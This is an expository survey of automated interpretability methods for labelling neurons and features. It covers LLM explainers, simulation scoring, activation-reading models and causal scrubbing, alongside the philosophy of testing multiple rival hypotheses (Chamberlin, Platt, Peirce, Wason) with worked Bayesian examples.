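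These results suggest that drawing more labels from an explainer mostly produces variations on the same few ideas. A label that it almost never writes will remain missing however long the list grows. Choosing the highest-scoring of many labels also slightly overstates how good that label is. When Choi and colleagues rescored their chosen labels on fresh text, the scores changed by 0.04 on average, usually downwards.

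### Separate labels for separate patterns

Keeping one label suits a component that does one thing, but for a polysemantic neuron, the best single label may be a vague phrase that covers several patterns. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) try to give each pattern its own label.

In their system, GPT-4o first writes broad descriptions that include every plausible clue from the top excerpts. It then splits them into single conditions, such as "activates when the '#' symbol is placed in comments within blocks of code". A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar wording, and one condition from each group becomes a starting label. GPT-4o then revises each label for up to five rounds. In each round, it sees the earlier versions with their scores and writes eight new ones, and the system keeps the best. OpenAI had already raised scores in 2023 by having GPT-4 think of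 counterexamples and revise its labels based on the neuron's activations on them.

Liu and colleagues found an average of about five patterns per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and a little over two in the smaller Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Revision raised the scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.10. In layer 5 of the Llama model, for example, the average rose from 0.453 to 0.508. The comparison is with the same system without the revision step, so it doesn't test whether several labels predict a neuron better than one good label.

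These counts may be too high, because NeuronScope groups sentences written by GPT-4o, and two sentences can describe one pattern in different ways. Choi and colleagues' method had described one Llama neuron as responding to the names of certain American cities, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, in contexts that often involve a university. NeuronScope gave the same neuron three labels: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and the names of any populated places in the world. These look more like a narrow, a middling and a broad hypothesis about one pattern than three separate patterns, because every mention of Rolla is also a mention of a populated place. If so, NeuronScope generated a useful set of competing hypotheses but reported all of them as true.

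### Labels from effects on output

Labels written from activating text cover only the input side of a hypothesis. To cover the output side, the explainer needs different evidence, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues collect in two ways.

One takes the feature's direction **v** and multiplies it by *W*, the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

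token scores = *W* · LayerNorm(**v**)

LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step. The explainer receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and describes what they have in common. Finding these tokens takes a single multiplication and no input text. The other method runs 32 short random texts through the model, fixes the feature at a high value, and records which tokens' scores change most. It takes slightly more compute, but it measures the feature's actual effect, including what later layers do with it.

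Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 100 features that each had two labels, one based on activating text and one based on promoted tokens, and compared the labels by hand. Both labels had passed their tests. The two were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the token-based label was a more general version of the other. In another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, and in 13% they had no clear relation. One feature activated on references to political events and milestones, while the tokens it promoted concerned days, weeks and months. So in more than half of these cases, the promoted tokens led to a candidate hypothesis that the activating text had not.

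Output evidence also provides hypotheses for "dead" features, which never activate on the dataset and so have no top examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the tokens each feature promotes to write prompts for 1,850 dead features. Of those from the residual stream, 62% activated on at least one prompt, compared with only 9% of those from MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start-of-text marker and one other token, so they provide little evidence about when a feature would activate in ordinary writing. The method also can't describe a feature whose role can't be expressed naturally in words, such as tracking position in a text.

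Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. In the layer they studied, features with poor input-based labels had slightly better output-based ones on average.

### Labelling groups of neurons in a circuit

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, apply both kinds of evidence to whole circuits. Their system first finds the neurons that matter for a set of prompts. For each neuron it then estimates how much every earlier token contributed to the activation, and how much the activation contributed to each likely next token. For a neuron with activation *m*, the two quantities are

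contribution of token *i* to the neuron = *xᵢ* · ∂*m*/∂*xᵢ*

contribution of the neuron to candidate word *j* = *m* · ∂*yⱼ*/∂*m*

where *xᵢ* is the vector that represents the token and *yⱼ* is the model's score for the word. The system groups neurons that have similar profiles, and explainer models write up to 20 input labels and 20 output labels for each group. Simulators score the labels, and the best of each kind survives. The profiles can reveal influences that a reader of highlighted tokens would miss. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

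They tested the labels on the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", for which researchers had already sorted the relevant neurons into eight groups by hand. The model's input labels scored 0.774 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.779. The model's output labels scored 0.812, and the expert's scored 0.648. As in Choi and colleagues' comparison, each of the model's labels was the best of many candidates.

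Arora and colleagues then ran the whole system without human help and ablated the groups it had found. The model normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Ablating the group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut this to 52.7% and raised the probability of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating a group labelled as producing the first token of a capital city changed the answer to "Texas", and both results are what one would expect if the labels were correct.

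The labels were less reliable on a harder case. Arora and colleagues took a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about leftover pills, and many rewordings of it. Ablating the group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, as its label would suggest. But ablating "medication safety deflection" lowered the rate to zero, although removing a safeguard should have raised it. Ablating "urgent medication reminders" also lowered it to zero, and they think this group is responsible for following instructions in general. Every prompt was a version of one message about pills, so the explainer had no way to tell from the evidence that the group might not be about medicine.

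### Models that read activations

In a newer approach, researchers train a language model to take another model's activations as input, rather than lists of examples and tokens, and to answer questions about those activations in words. Pan and colleagues introduced one of the first such systems, LatentQA, in 2024. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda by Barez at the University of Oxford, describes how the training works.

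Researchers give the target model a prompt with a known property, such as an instruction to answer as Harry Potter, and record its activations. They write a question about that property, such as "What persona is the model adopting?", and train the reading model to answer "Harry Potter" from the activations. After training it on many such examples, they can ask it about activations whose contents they don't know.

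Two systems from 2025 extended the idea. Activation Oracles, by Karvonen and colleagues, use about a million training examples and work better on unfamiliar cases, including activations from versions of the target model that were trained further. Predictive Concept Decoders, by Huang and colleagues, use an encoder that represents the activations with only 16 active concepts from a learned set. A decoder has to answer from those concepts alone, so a researcher can trace an answer back to them. Barez also cites a 2025 result by Li and colleagues that models trained to explain their own computations explained them better than outside models did.

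A researcher can quickly ask a reading model about one puzzling answer without first collecting thousands of texts. But its reply usually covers everything a layer holds on one input, while a functional hypothesis is about one component across many inputs. The reply may also describe information that is in the layer but doesn't affect what the studied model does next. The reading model is most reliable on the kinds of property its training data covered. Barez points out that one can trust it about hair colour, for instance, only to the extent that the data covered such concepts.

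### The Oxford agenda

In a January 2026 agenda, Barez prefers explicit hypotheses to a learned translation from activations into words. Barez argues that a system trained to answer accurately may produce explanations that sound right but don't help an expert catch the model's mistakes.

The agenda's main example is a medical model that advises against surgery and has a neuron that activates on "patient age 72". The neuron might detect age, but it might also detect risk factors, numbers above 50 or the concept of an elderly patient. Someone who wanted to stop the model from discriminating by age might suppress the neuron. If the neuron detects risk factors, this would remove a legitimate part of the diagnosis.

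Barez therefore wants the system to write down several possible mechanisms at different levels of abstraction. Age might lower the recommendation directly, act through a general assessment of risk, activate what the model learned about surgery on old people, or matter only in combination with symptoms. The system would rank these candidates by how likely they are and how easy they are to test, then look for cases where they predict different results. For example, comparing a young patient who has many risk factors with an old patient who has few would show whether the model responds to age itself or to overall risk.

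The agenda also proposes grading the candidate set itself by whether it includes the true mechanism (coverage), how many candidates the system has to test before it finds the right one, and whether the system finds the right level of abstraction. Simulation scores measure none of these. Researchers can measure coverage only in artificial networks where they built in the mechanism, so good coverage there might not carry over to a real model.

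This is a plan without results. The proposed system includes a reading model trained in the style of LatentQA, and Barez calls such models complementary, suggesting that they could supply candidate concepts and first explanations. Barez's disagreement with proponents of activation readers is therefore narrow, and concerns whether the models' answers should be treated as final.

### What a high score leaves open

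A label's score depends only on the predictions the simulator makes from it, so two labels that lead to the same predictions get the same score. In "My cat chased a dog", the label "pets" scored 0.98. The labels "mammals", "animals" and "nouns" would score the same, because "cat" and "dog" are the only words in the sentence that fit any of them. If the explainer had written only "cats" and "pets", the researcher would see "pets" win clearly with a nearly perfect score, and would have no sign that three other labels fit equally well.

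More test text helps only if it contains cases on which rival hypotheses make different predictions. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that activates on mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has roughly a 90% chance of containing neither. Any label that predicts no activation on such a sample would get a perfect score, including "Socrates", "Los Angeles" or even "volcanoes". If researchers use top-activating text instead, and Socrates produces the stronger activations, the label "Socrates" will score well and Los Angeles may never appear in the text.

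Low scores are more informative than high ones. If all the labels for a component score badly, either the right one is missing or no short description exists, so the researcher knows to keep looking. A high score shows that the list contains a label that predicts the chosen text, but it gives no information about labels that nobody wrote.

Something like this seems to have happened with the labels from 2023. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-2 XL neurons activate on all the text that fits their labels and on no other text. They also intervened on the neurons to test whether each one plays a causal role in how the model handles the concept in its label. Even the labels GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates, and their neurons played little or no causal role. Choi and colleagues noticed a similar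 problem in their own, better-scoring collection, where neurons with biblical labels were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

Averages over many components can hide such errors. Zhang and Wang compared hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found that the features contributing most to the total activation were systematically harder to interpret than the rest. An ordinary average weights these features the same as ones that rarely activate, so a set of labels can score well overall but be least reliable where researchers would use it most.

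Vague labels add to the difficulty because they can cover several hypotheses at once. Atkinson and Feucht observe that many of the best-performing labels are extremely vague. Huang and colleagues suggest writing labels in a language with fixed rules, such as a programming language, so that anyone could work out which inputs a label covers. Most systems still use ordinary English, so the simulator determines what a label like "concepts related to stability" includes.

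## Listing rival hypotheses before running an experiment

One response to the problem of labels that nobody proposed is to write down several explanations of a component before testing any of them. Researchers can then see which experiments are worth running, since an experiment can favour one explanation over another only if the two predict different results. This argument is much older than neural networks, and its best-known version comes from geology.

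### Chamberlin and the single favoured idea

In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the American geologist T. C. Chamberlin distinguished three ways of using hypotheses. In 1897 he published a shorter, revised version that dealt only with geology.

Chamberlin called the first and worst way the method of the ruling theory. A scientist sees something new, quickly thinks of an explanation, and at first holds it tentatively. But people grow fond of their own ideas as they do of their children, and Chamberlin thought this affection distorted everything that followed. The scientist notices the facts that fit, overlooks those that don't, and then stretches both theory and facts to make them agree. The scientist may sincerely feel cautious throughout, but the theory is, in Chamberlin's words, "lovingly tentative, and not impartially tentative".

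A vague feature label makes it easy to interpret results as support after seeing them. Someone who has decided that a feature represents the Byzantine Empire can count a passage about the Ottomans as support, because the Ottomans conquered Constantinople, and can do the same with a passage about mosaics. Each reading is reasonable by itself, but a label that fits both passages is hard to prove wrong.

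Earlier reformers tried to solve the problem by telling scientists to collect facts and stop theorizing. Chamberlin agreed that people should find out what is there before asking how it came about, and the same reasoning supports reading a component's examples without a list of expected answers. But he thought that research without any theory soon produced only "dead unmeaning facts", because a small detail often matters only in light of a hypothesis. For example, the fact that a word follows "in" is trivial until someone suggests that the component responds to whatever follows "in".

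The second method, the working hypothesis, uses an explanation only as a guide to what to look for next. Chamberlin considered it a great improvement, but a scientist with one working hypothesis can become as attached to it as to a theory. He therefore recommended a third method, in which the scientist tries to develop every reasonable explanation from the start. A scientist with several hypotheses has less reason to favour one of them. The investigation also becomes more thorough, because each hypothesis suggests tests that the others do not.

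Chamberlin admitted two drawbacks. People can only put one line of thought into words at a time, so those who follow several find it hard to explain their thinking and tend to say little. Students also find a single cause more interesting than an estimate of what several causes contributed.

He offered no measurements and appealed instead to other naturalists' experience. The psychological part of his argument is also open to doubt, since a researcher can list one serious hypothesis and four weak ones, reject the weak ones, and still believe the test was fair. A list helps only if the researcher could imagine each hypothesis turning out to be right.

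### Platt's strong inference

In *Strong Inference* (1964), the biophysicist John Platt turned Chamberlin's advice into a routine. Researchers should devise alternative hypotheses, design an experiment whose possible results would each exclude at least one of them, carry it out cleanly, and repeat the process with more detailed versions of the hypotheses that survive. Platt compared this to climbing a tree, where each experiment's result determines which branch to take.

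One of his examples is benzene, a molecule with six carbon atoms in a ring. Chemists wanted to know whether the bonds around the ring alternated between two kinds or were all equivalent. Replacing two of the hydrogen atoms should give five different compounds if the bonds alternated and three if they were equivalent. They found three. They didn't need precise measurements, because they had worked out in advance what each hypothesis implied.

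Platt also retells an argument from a 1958 conference, where the physicist Leo Szilard complained that biologists were running experiments too soon. Szilard said that if they paused to think about how cells could possibly make proteins, they would find only about five ways, and a few experiments would be enough to distinguish them.

For everyday use, Platt recommended asking of any hypothesis what experiment could disprove it, and of any experiment what hypothesis it disproves. The second question is hard to answer well for much of the work on neural networks. Suppose a researcher believes that a neuron detects cities, ablates it, and finds that the model gets worse at geography questions. The result rules out the hypothesis that the neuron has no effect on those questions. But the neuron might instead detect countries, proper nouns or the format of a quiz question, and the result doesn't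 favor the city hypothesis over any of these.

Like Chamberlin, Platt thought that rival hypotheses improved scientists' behaviour. When each scientist in a field has one hypothesis, they resist its being disproved because that would be a personal defeat, and working from a shared list removes this reason to resist.

Platt's main evidence was that molecular biology and particle physics were advancing faster than other fields and used the method more systematically. This is weak support, because he chose the fields knowing they had succeeded and didn't look for slow fields that used the method or fast ones that ignored it. He also mentioned other reasons for their success, including a few influential teachers and, in physics, experiments so expensive that people had to plan them carefully. Later critics complained that he idealized both fields and simplified their history.

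### When several causes act together

At the same conference, a cell biologist objected to Szilard's approach, saying that no two cells behave alike and that biology studies "heterogeneous systems". Another participant replied that one should study the simplest system with the properties of interest. Platt agreed, noting that many of the recent successes had come from such systems.

Platt's procedure works by exclusion, which assumes that no two of the hypotheses are true together. If two are, evidence for one is not evidence against the other, and a researcher who treats it that way will reject a true hypothesis.

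Chamberlin had already dealt with this, using the basins of the Great Lakes. Some geologists argued that the basins were old river valleys whose outlets had become blocked, others that glaciers had dug them out, and others that the earth's crust had sunk beneath them. Chamberlin thought there was good evidence for all three explanations but that none was sufficient alone, so geologists had to work out how much each had contributed. He considered this one of the main advantages of his method, because a geologist who starts with all three will keep looking after finding signs of glaciers instead of stopping there. Elliott and Brook (2007), in *Revisiting Chamberlin*, argue that later scientists have often forgotten or misrepresented the core of his message, and they stress his attention to complexity.

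A researcher can allow for combined causes by varying each one separately. Suppose a neuron might respond to capital cities, to the word after "in", or to both. Four kinds of input cover the combinations, and the table gives invented activations for two neurons.

| Input | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Capital city after "in" | 8 | 8 |
| Capital city elsewhere | 5 | 0 |
| Another word after "in" | 3 | 0 |
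| Another word elsewhere | 0 | 0 |

For neuron A, the two causes add up, with the capital contributing 5 and the position 3. Neuron B activates only when both conditions hold, so "capital cities after 'in'" describes it better than either condition alone. Someone who tested only capitals against non-capitals after "in" would get 8 against 3 for neuron A and 8 against 0 for neuron B, and might reasonably call both capital detectors.

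### Peirce on generating and ranking

Neither Chamberlin nor Platt explained where hypotheses come from or which to test first. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) worked on both questions for decades. He used "abduction" to mean reasoning from a surprising fact to hypotheses that would explain it. Some philosophers say he meant the term to cover only inventing hypotheses, while others say it covered only choosing which to pursue. In *Abduction*, Mohammadian argues that Peirce's mature theory has two phases, first inventing hypotheses and then ranking them.

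The first phase is puzzling because any fact has an unlimited number of possible explanations. Peirce imagined a physicist who sees something odd in the laboratory and wonders whether the planets caused it, or a mystical word the dowager empress of China had spoken a year earlier. Yet he thought physicists usually came close to the truth within a dozen guesses. He attributed this to an instinct for guessing well, which evolution had favoured because people who misjudged whether a stick could kill a mammoth were less likely to survive.

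If Peirce was right about the origin of our instinct for guessing, there is little reason to trust it inside a neural network, because human ancestors had to guess about animals, tools and one another, but not about matrices. The natural guess was wrong for the transformer that added numbers by combining waves, which is a reason to search deliberately for candidate hypotheses as well as write down the ones that come to mind.

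In the second phase, the researcher ranks the candidates, since testing them in random order would waste effort. Peirce called the standard for ranking the economy of research, meaning economy of money, time, thought and energy. A hypothesis ranks higher if testing it takes few of these resources, if it is easy to refute, and if the test is likely to raise further questions. Peirce also favoured hypotheses that are simple, broad in scope and in agreement with well-established beliefs.

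A high rank does not make a hypothesis more likely to be true. As Mohammadian explains, Peirce thought that abduction only adds a hypothesis to the queue for testing and commits the researcher to nothing. Suppose one candidate has a 20% chance of being right and takes a minute to test, because the relevant texts have already been through the model. Another has a 40% chance but takes a day. Testing the less likely one first makes sense, because it delays the other test by at most a minute.

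A hypothesis's place in the testing order is easy to confuse with its estimated probability because some of Peirce's criteria for what to test first, such as simplicity, are signs of truth according to certain later philosophers. A researcher can avoid the confusion by recording the two in separate columns.

### A worked example with five candidates

Suppose the top-activating examples for a neuron are "Paris", "Berlin" and "Tokyo". Each word follows "in", and every passage is travel writing. At least five hypotheses fit. The neuron could respond to capital cities, any city, any place, any capitalized word after "in", or any proper noun in travel writing.

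More examples of the same kind would fit all five hypotheses. To find better tests, the researcher lists what each one predicts for a range of new inputs, with "yes" meaning the neuron should activate.

| Test input | Capital cities | Any city | Any place | Capitalized word after "in" | Proper noun in travel writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in Madrid", travel guide | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
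| "in Chicago", travel guide | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "in Bavaria", travel guide | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "Madrid" opening a sentence, financial news | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| "Chicago" opening a sentence, financial news | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| "in March", financial news | no | no | no | yes | no |
| "with Lufthansa", travel guide | no | no | no | no | yes |

Every pair of columns differs somewhere, so these inputs could in principle separate all five candidates. The first row separates none of them.

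The researcher has no reason yet to prefer any candidate, so each starts with a probability of 0.20. Neurons are also untidy. Assume that on any one input there is a 10% chance that the neuron behaves differently from what the true hypothesis predicts, perhaps because something else in the sentence interferes. Bayes' theorem then gives the new probability of a hypothesis *H* after a result *r*:

P(*H* | *r*) = P(*r* | *H*) P(*H*) / Σ P(*r* | *Hᵢ*) P(*Hᵢ*)

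The sum in the denominator runs over all five hypotheses.

The researcher tries "in Chicago" in a travel guide, and the neuron does not activate. If the neuron responds to capitals, the probability of this result was 0.9. Under each of the other four hypotheses it was 0.1. So the probability of "capital cities" becomes

(0.9 × 0.20) / (0.9 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.20) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

Each of the others falls from 0.20 to about 0.08.

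Suppose the researcher had instead tried "in Madrid" in a travel guide and the neuron had activated. All five hypotheses gave this result a probability of 0.9, so the probability of "capital cities" would still be 0.18 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.20. The result would probably feel like support for "capital cities", but it would fit the other four hypotheses equally well. Fifty more activations on capitals after "in" in travel guides would not change the probabilities either.

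The word "Madrid" becomes a useful test when it appears in a different context. At the start of a sentence in financial news, it should activate the neuron under three of the hypotheses but not the other two.

The most useful test on average is the one that divides the probability most evenly. A researcher can calculate this before running anything. Let *p* be the overall probability that the neuron does not activate, averaged over the five hypotheses, and let *h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which measures in bits how uncertain a yes-or-no result is. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The expected information from a test is then

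*h*(*p*) − *h*(0.1)

The second term subtracts the uncertainty that comes only from noise in the neuron's response. For "in Madrid" in a travel guide, *p* is 0.10 and the expected information is zero. For "in Chicago" in a travel guide, *p* is 0.26 and the expected information is 0.36 bits. For "Madrid" at the start of a sentence in financial news, *p* is 0.42 and the expected information is 0.51 bits.

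The Chicago test was a slightly lucky choice. The neuron was much more likely to activate, and if it had, the probability of "capital cities" would have dropped to 0.03 while the other four hypotheses stayed tied at 0.24 each. Madrid in financial news would have been a better first test, though the order hardly matters with only five candidates and quick tests. It matters more when each test requires a new dataset or a long series of interventions.

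The figure of 0.69 also depends on the assumptions. If the researcher had given "capital cities" a starting probability of only 0.05, the same result would have raised it to 0.32. The calculation also divides all the probability among five hypotheses, which assumes that one of them is right. "Cities outside the United States" fits the three original examples and predicts no activation on Chicago, but it isn't on the list.

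A sensible next test is "in Munich" in a travel guide, because Munich is neither a capital nor in the United States. If the neuron doesn't activate on Munich either, the probability of "capital cities" among the original five hypotheses rises to 0.95, assuming errors on the two inputs are independent. The result also counts against the hypothesis about the United States.

### Where to look for rivals

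All five candidates came from asking what the top examples had in common, so they all describe the neuron's inputs and resemble one another. Other starting points give different kinds of rival hypotheses.

One way to generate hypotheses is to ask how a program could do the task. To find how deeply a list is nested, a programmer might keep a running count of brackets or look back for the last unclosed bracket. The small Python model instead averaged a bracket detector over the whole text, but someone who had written down both methods would still have had predictions to compare with its mistakes. It then helps to ask which of the methods the network could have learned. A large network trained for a long time can learn a complicated procedure, and some procedures suit a transformer better than others.

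Shallow shortcuts belong on the list too. A language model has limited capacity, and training rewards it most for getting common patterns right, so for a particular pattern it may learn only a crude rule that nearly always works. In the sentences about Mary and John, the natural description of the task is "find the person who receives the drink". GPT-2 small does something closer to "find the name that occurs only once", which gives the same answer without using the meaning of giving or receiving. People tend to assume that a network does a task as they would, so they can easily leave out the cruder hypothesis. For the city neuron, one such shortcut is "capitalized word after 'in'", since these words are very often places.

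Some model behaviour doesn't help predict ordinary text. An early OpenAI model, text-ada-001, continued the string "This&is&a&sentence&" by repeating "&is&a&sentence&", though few web pages look like that. The most likely explanation is that repeating earlier text is useful in general, and the model repeated text here because the input was strange. If so, a researcher who looked for a component that handles ampersands would be on the wrong track.

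The dataset can also create a pattern. If every example shares two properties, a component that responds to one will appear to respond to the other. Wang and colleagues met this problem when studying the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. They knew that these heads signal to the name movers which name to avoid, but the signal could have been the name itself, a fixed position such as the eleventh token, a distance such as five tokens back, or "the second name in the sentence". In their original sentences, all of these could pick out the same word. They therefore wrote new sentences in which these descriptions picked out different words, and patched in activations from those. The heads turned out to carry information about both the name and its position, so again two of the rival hypotheses were partly right.

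The city neuron's top examples may be travel writing only because of what the dataset contains. If it has many travel guides and few other texts that mention Tokyo, the top examples will come from travel guides whatever the neuron responds to.

Asking how a neuron affects the model's output suggests hypotheses that reading examples would not. The city neuron might raise the probability of a country's name, as in "Paris, France". It might promote words about hotels and museums, or make the model less likely to repeat the city's name in the next few words. Each of these is compatible with several of the five hypotheses about what activates the neuron, so the researcher needs a second list for hypotheses about output.

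The last hypothesis is that the component has no distinct function. Researchers choose a neuron because it is a convenient unit, but it may be an arbitrary part of a computation spread over hundreds of neurons. Training can also produce several components that do the same job. This is likely when developers use dropout, which switches off random components during training.

If the neuron is nothing special, a random mixture of neurons from the same layer should fit the label "capital cities" about as well, and ablating the neuron should not affect the model's predictions on text about capitals more than on other text. But finding no effect on one prompt is weak evidence, because the neuron may matter on other prompts, as the "green" feature did for colour codes.

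A precise hypothesis is better than a vague one, whatever its source. "Responds to geography" would pass almost any test in the table, whereas "responds to capital cities and to no other places" could fail the first one. When a precise hypothesis fails, the researcher can see which word to change.

### What people do with only one hypothesis

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, the psychologist Peter Wason (1960) studied how people form and test hypotheses. He told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover it by writing down other sets of three numbers and their reasons for choosing each one. After each set, he told them whether it fitted. They were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

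The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Most students first thought of a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up by two. They would try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and the answer was always yes, because numbers that go up by two are also in increasing order. Testing the city neuron on more and more capitals has the same problem.

Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced a rule. The six successful students had tried an average of 8.0 sets before announcing, compared with 3.7 for those whose first announcement was wrong. The successful students had also often tried sets that broke the rules they were considering, while 15 of the 22 who began with a wrong rule had tried none.

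Some students found it hard to give up a hypothesis. In 18 of the 22 cases, the reason a student gave for the first set became at least part of the rule they announced. Slightly more than half the time, students who learned that a rule was wrong next proposed a set that still fitted it. Three students announced the same rule again in different words, apparently believing it was new. One of them first said that the middle number is the average of the other two, then that the first two numbers differ by the same amount as the last two. Researchers who revise a label with the help of a language model could easily make the same mistake, since two differently worded labels can cover the same inputs.

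Wason concluded that few intelligent adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a problem doesn't look scientific. He thought they could have done so without thinking of a rival hypothesis, since anyone who believes the rule is "going up by two" can try a set of numbers that doesn't go up by two.

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, defended the students. They called the students' approach a positive test strategy, meaning that people examine cases where they would expect to find the property if their hypothesis were true. This is different from avoiding evidence against the hypothesis. Someone who believes that a certain kind of star has planets does a positive test by looking at such a star, and can easily find that it has none.

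Whether positive or negative tests are better at exposing a mistake depends on the sizes of two groups. Let *t* be the proportion of all cases that have the property, and *h* the proportion that the hypothesis picks out. Let *z*⁺ be the chance that a positive test exposes an error, and *z*⁻ the chance that a negative test does. Then

*z*⁺ = 1 − *t*/*h* + *z*⁻(1 − *h*)/*h*

If the hypothesis is about the right size, so that *h* = *t*, this becomes

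*z*⁺ = *z*⁻(1 − *t*)/*t*

Suppose an incorrect hypothesis picks out as many cases as actually have the property. It then wrongly includes as many cases as it wrongly leaves out. If fewer than half of all cases have the property, the hypothesis picks out fewer cases than it excludes, so errors make up a larger share of the cases it picks out. A positive test, which checks one of those cases, is therefore more likely to expose an error than a negative test, which checks an excluded case.

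Components that rarely activate fit this description well. Suppose a feature activates on 1% of tokens and its label also covers 1%, but the label wrongly includes 0.3% of all tokens and misses another 0.3%. A random token that the label covers has a 30% chance of exposing the error, compared with about 0.3% for a random token outside the label, so the positive test is 99 times as likely to expose it.

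Wason's task is a special case because the first guess is far too narrow. About one in six sets of three numbers is in increasing order, and a tiny fraction of these go up by two. When the guess lies entirely inside the true rule, *z*⁺ is zero, and positive tests can never reveal the mistake. When the guess is too broad, only positive tests can reveal it. If the city neuron really responds to any city, someone who believes in "capital cities" can't discover the mistake by testing more capitals, just as Wason's students couldn't by testing more numbers that go up by two. Someone who believes in "any place" would discover the mistake by testing Bavaria.

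Researchers don't know which of these situations they are in. Having a rival hypothesis can help, as Klayman and Ha show with a 1980 experiment by Tweney and colleagues. The task had the same structure as Wason's, but the experimenter labelled each set DAX or MED instead of saying whether it fitted a rule. DAX meant increasing order, and MED meant everything else. Participants had two rules to discover, and they tested each one with sets they expected to fit it. They made even fewer negative tests than usual, but they solved the problem much more often.

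This is probably the best experimental support for listing rivals. People didn't have to overcome their habit of looking for examples that fit, because an example of one hypothesis served as a test of the other. In the same way, someone who takes "any city" seriously will try Chicago without having to set out to disprove "capital cities". *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* likewise describes the usual failure as not considering alternatives, and points out that people can solve Wason's problem without trying to disprove anything.

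The experiment is limited because its wording supplied the second hypothesis. It shows that people reason better when they have a rival hypothesis, but not that they can invent good ones or that a list of five is better than a list of two. The participants also received an immediate and correct answer about every set of numbers, whereas a neuron's activation is seldom so easy to interpret.

### What people forget to list

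A long list can seem complete when it isn't. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied this by asking people why a car might fail to start. They used fault trees, which engineers use to sort everything that could go wrong with a system into branches.

Experienced mechanics saw a tree that sorted the reasons a car won't start into seven branches, including the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, vandalism and, last, "all other problems". They imagined 100 cases in which a car wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group of mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches.

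The missing causes still happened, so the second group should have moved all of those cases to "all other problems", but that branch grew by only about half the right amount. For instance, if the three missing branches had accounted for 40 cases in the full tree, the mechanics would have moved about 20 of them to "all other problems" and spread the rest over the other remaining branches. People who weren't mechanics made a larger error. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later found the same pattern. People who knew more about the subject were less biased, but they still didn't adjust fully.

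Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations. The main one was that people judge how likely a cause is by how easily they can think of it, so causes that nobody mentions seem rare. Unclear boundaries between the branches added to the error, since people could assign a cause to more than one branch.

The estimates in these experiments were about a familiar machine, and a mechanic would have recognized every missing branch at once. A researcher studying a neuron has a harder task, because the missing hypothesis may be one that nobody has thought of. The five candidates for the city neuron each started with a probability of 0.20, which left nothing for explanations outside the list. The mechanics' estimates suggest that a researcher who adds "something else" as a sixth candidate will probably still give it too little.

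## Whether the hard part is proposing hypotheses or testing them

An incomplete list of hypotheses does more harm when good hypotheses are hard to find. If they are easy to find, a researcher whose candidates all fail can write more, but otherwise better tests will only reject one wrong hypothesis after another.

### Why the origin of a hypothesis might not matter

In 1938 the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, in which a scientist thinks of an idea, from the context of justification, in which the scientist defends it. He left the study of discovery to psychologists and sociologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*. He granted that discoveries often follow the pattern of induction, but regarded this as merely a fact about how people think.

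Karl Popper separated proposing hypotheses from testing them more sharply in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934. He thought that how someone comes up with a new idea, whether a musical theme or a scientific theory, may interest psychologists but has no bearing on whether the idea is any good. Logic applies only once the idea exists, when one can ask whether it is testable or contradicts other statements. Since no method reliably produces new ideas, he concluded, philosophers can set standards only for testing them.

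Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton believed that deriving a proposition from observations in the right way made it more secure. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens instead tested a proposition by comparing its consequences with observations, an approach that became more widespread in the 19th century. On this approach, a hypothesis reached by a lucky guess is as good as one carefully derived if both make the same successful predictions.

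On this view, a neuron's label deserves the same trust whether an expert spent an hour on it or a language model wrote it for a few cents, provided it passes the same tests on fresh inputs. One practical argument for this is that a good test will reject a false hypothesis, whereas deriving a hypothesis carefully doesn't prevent a bad test from passing a false one. The inputs have to be fresh because the best of many labels tends to score a little too well on the text researchers used to choose it.

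### Causal scrubbing

If only tests count, interpretability needs a good general test. Researchers had usually invented a new way to evaluate each explanation, so *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety lab Redwood Research, proposed a standard procedure.

The researcher first has to state the hypothesis precisely. They draw the network as a graph in which each node is a computation and each arrow carries one node's result to another. They then draw a second, usually much smaller graph of the calculation they believe the network performs, and match each of its nodes to a node in the network. They believe the network's unmatched nodes have no effect on the behaviour.

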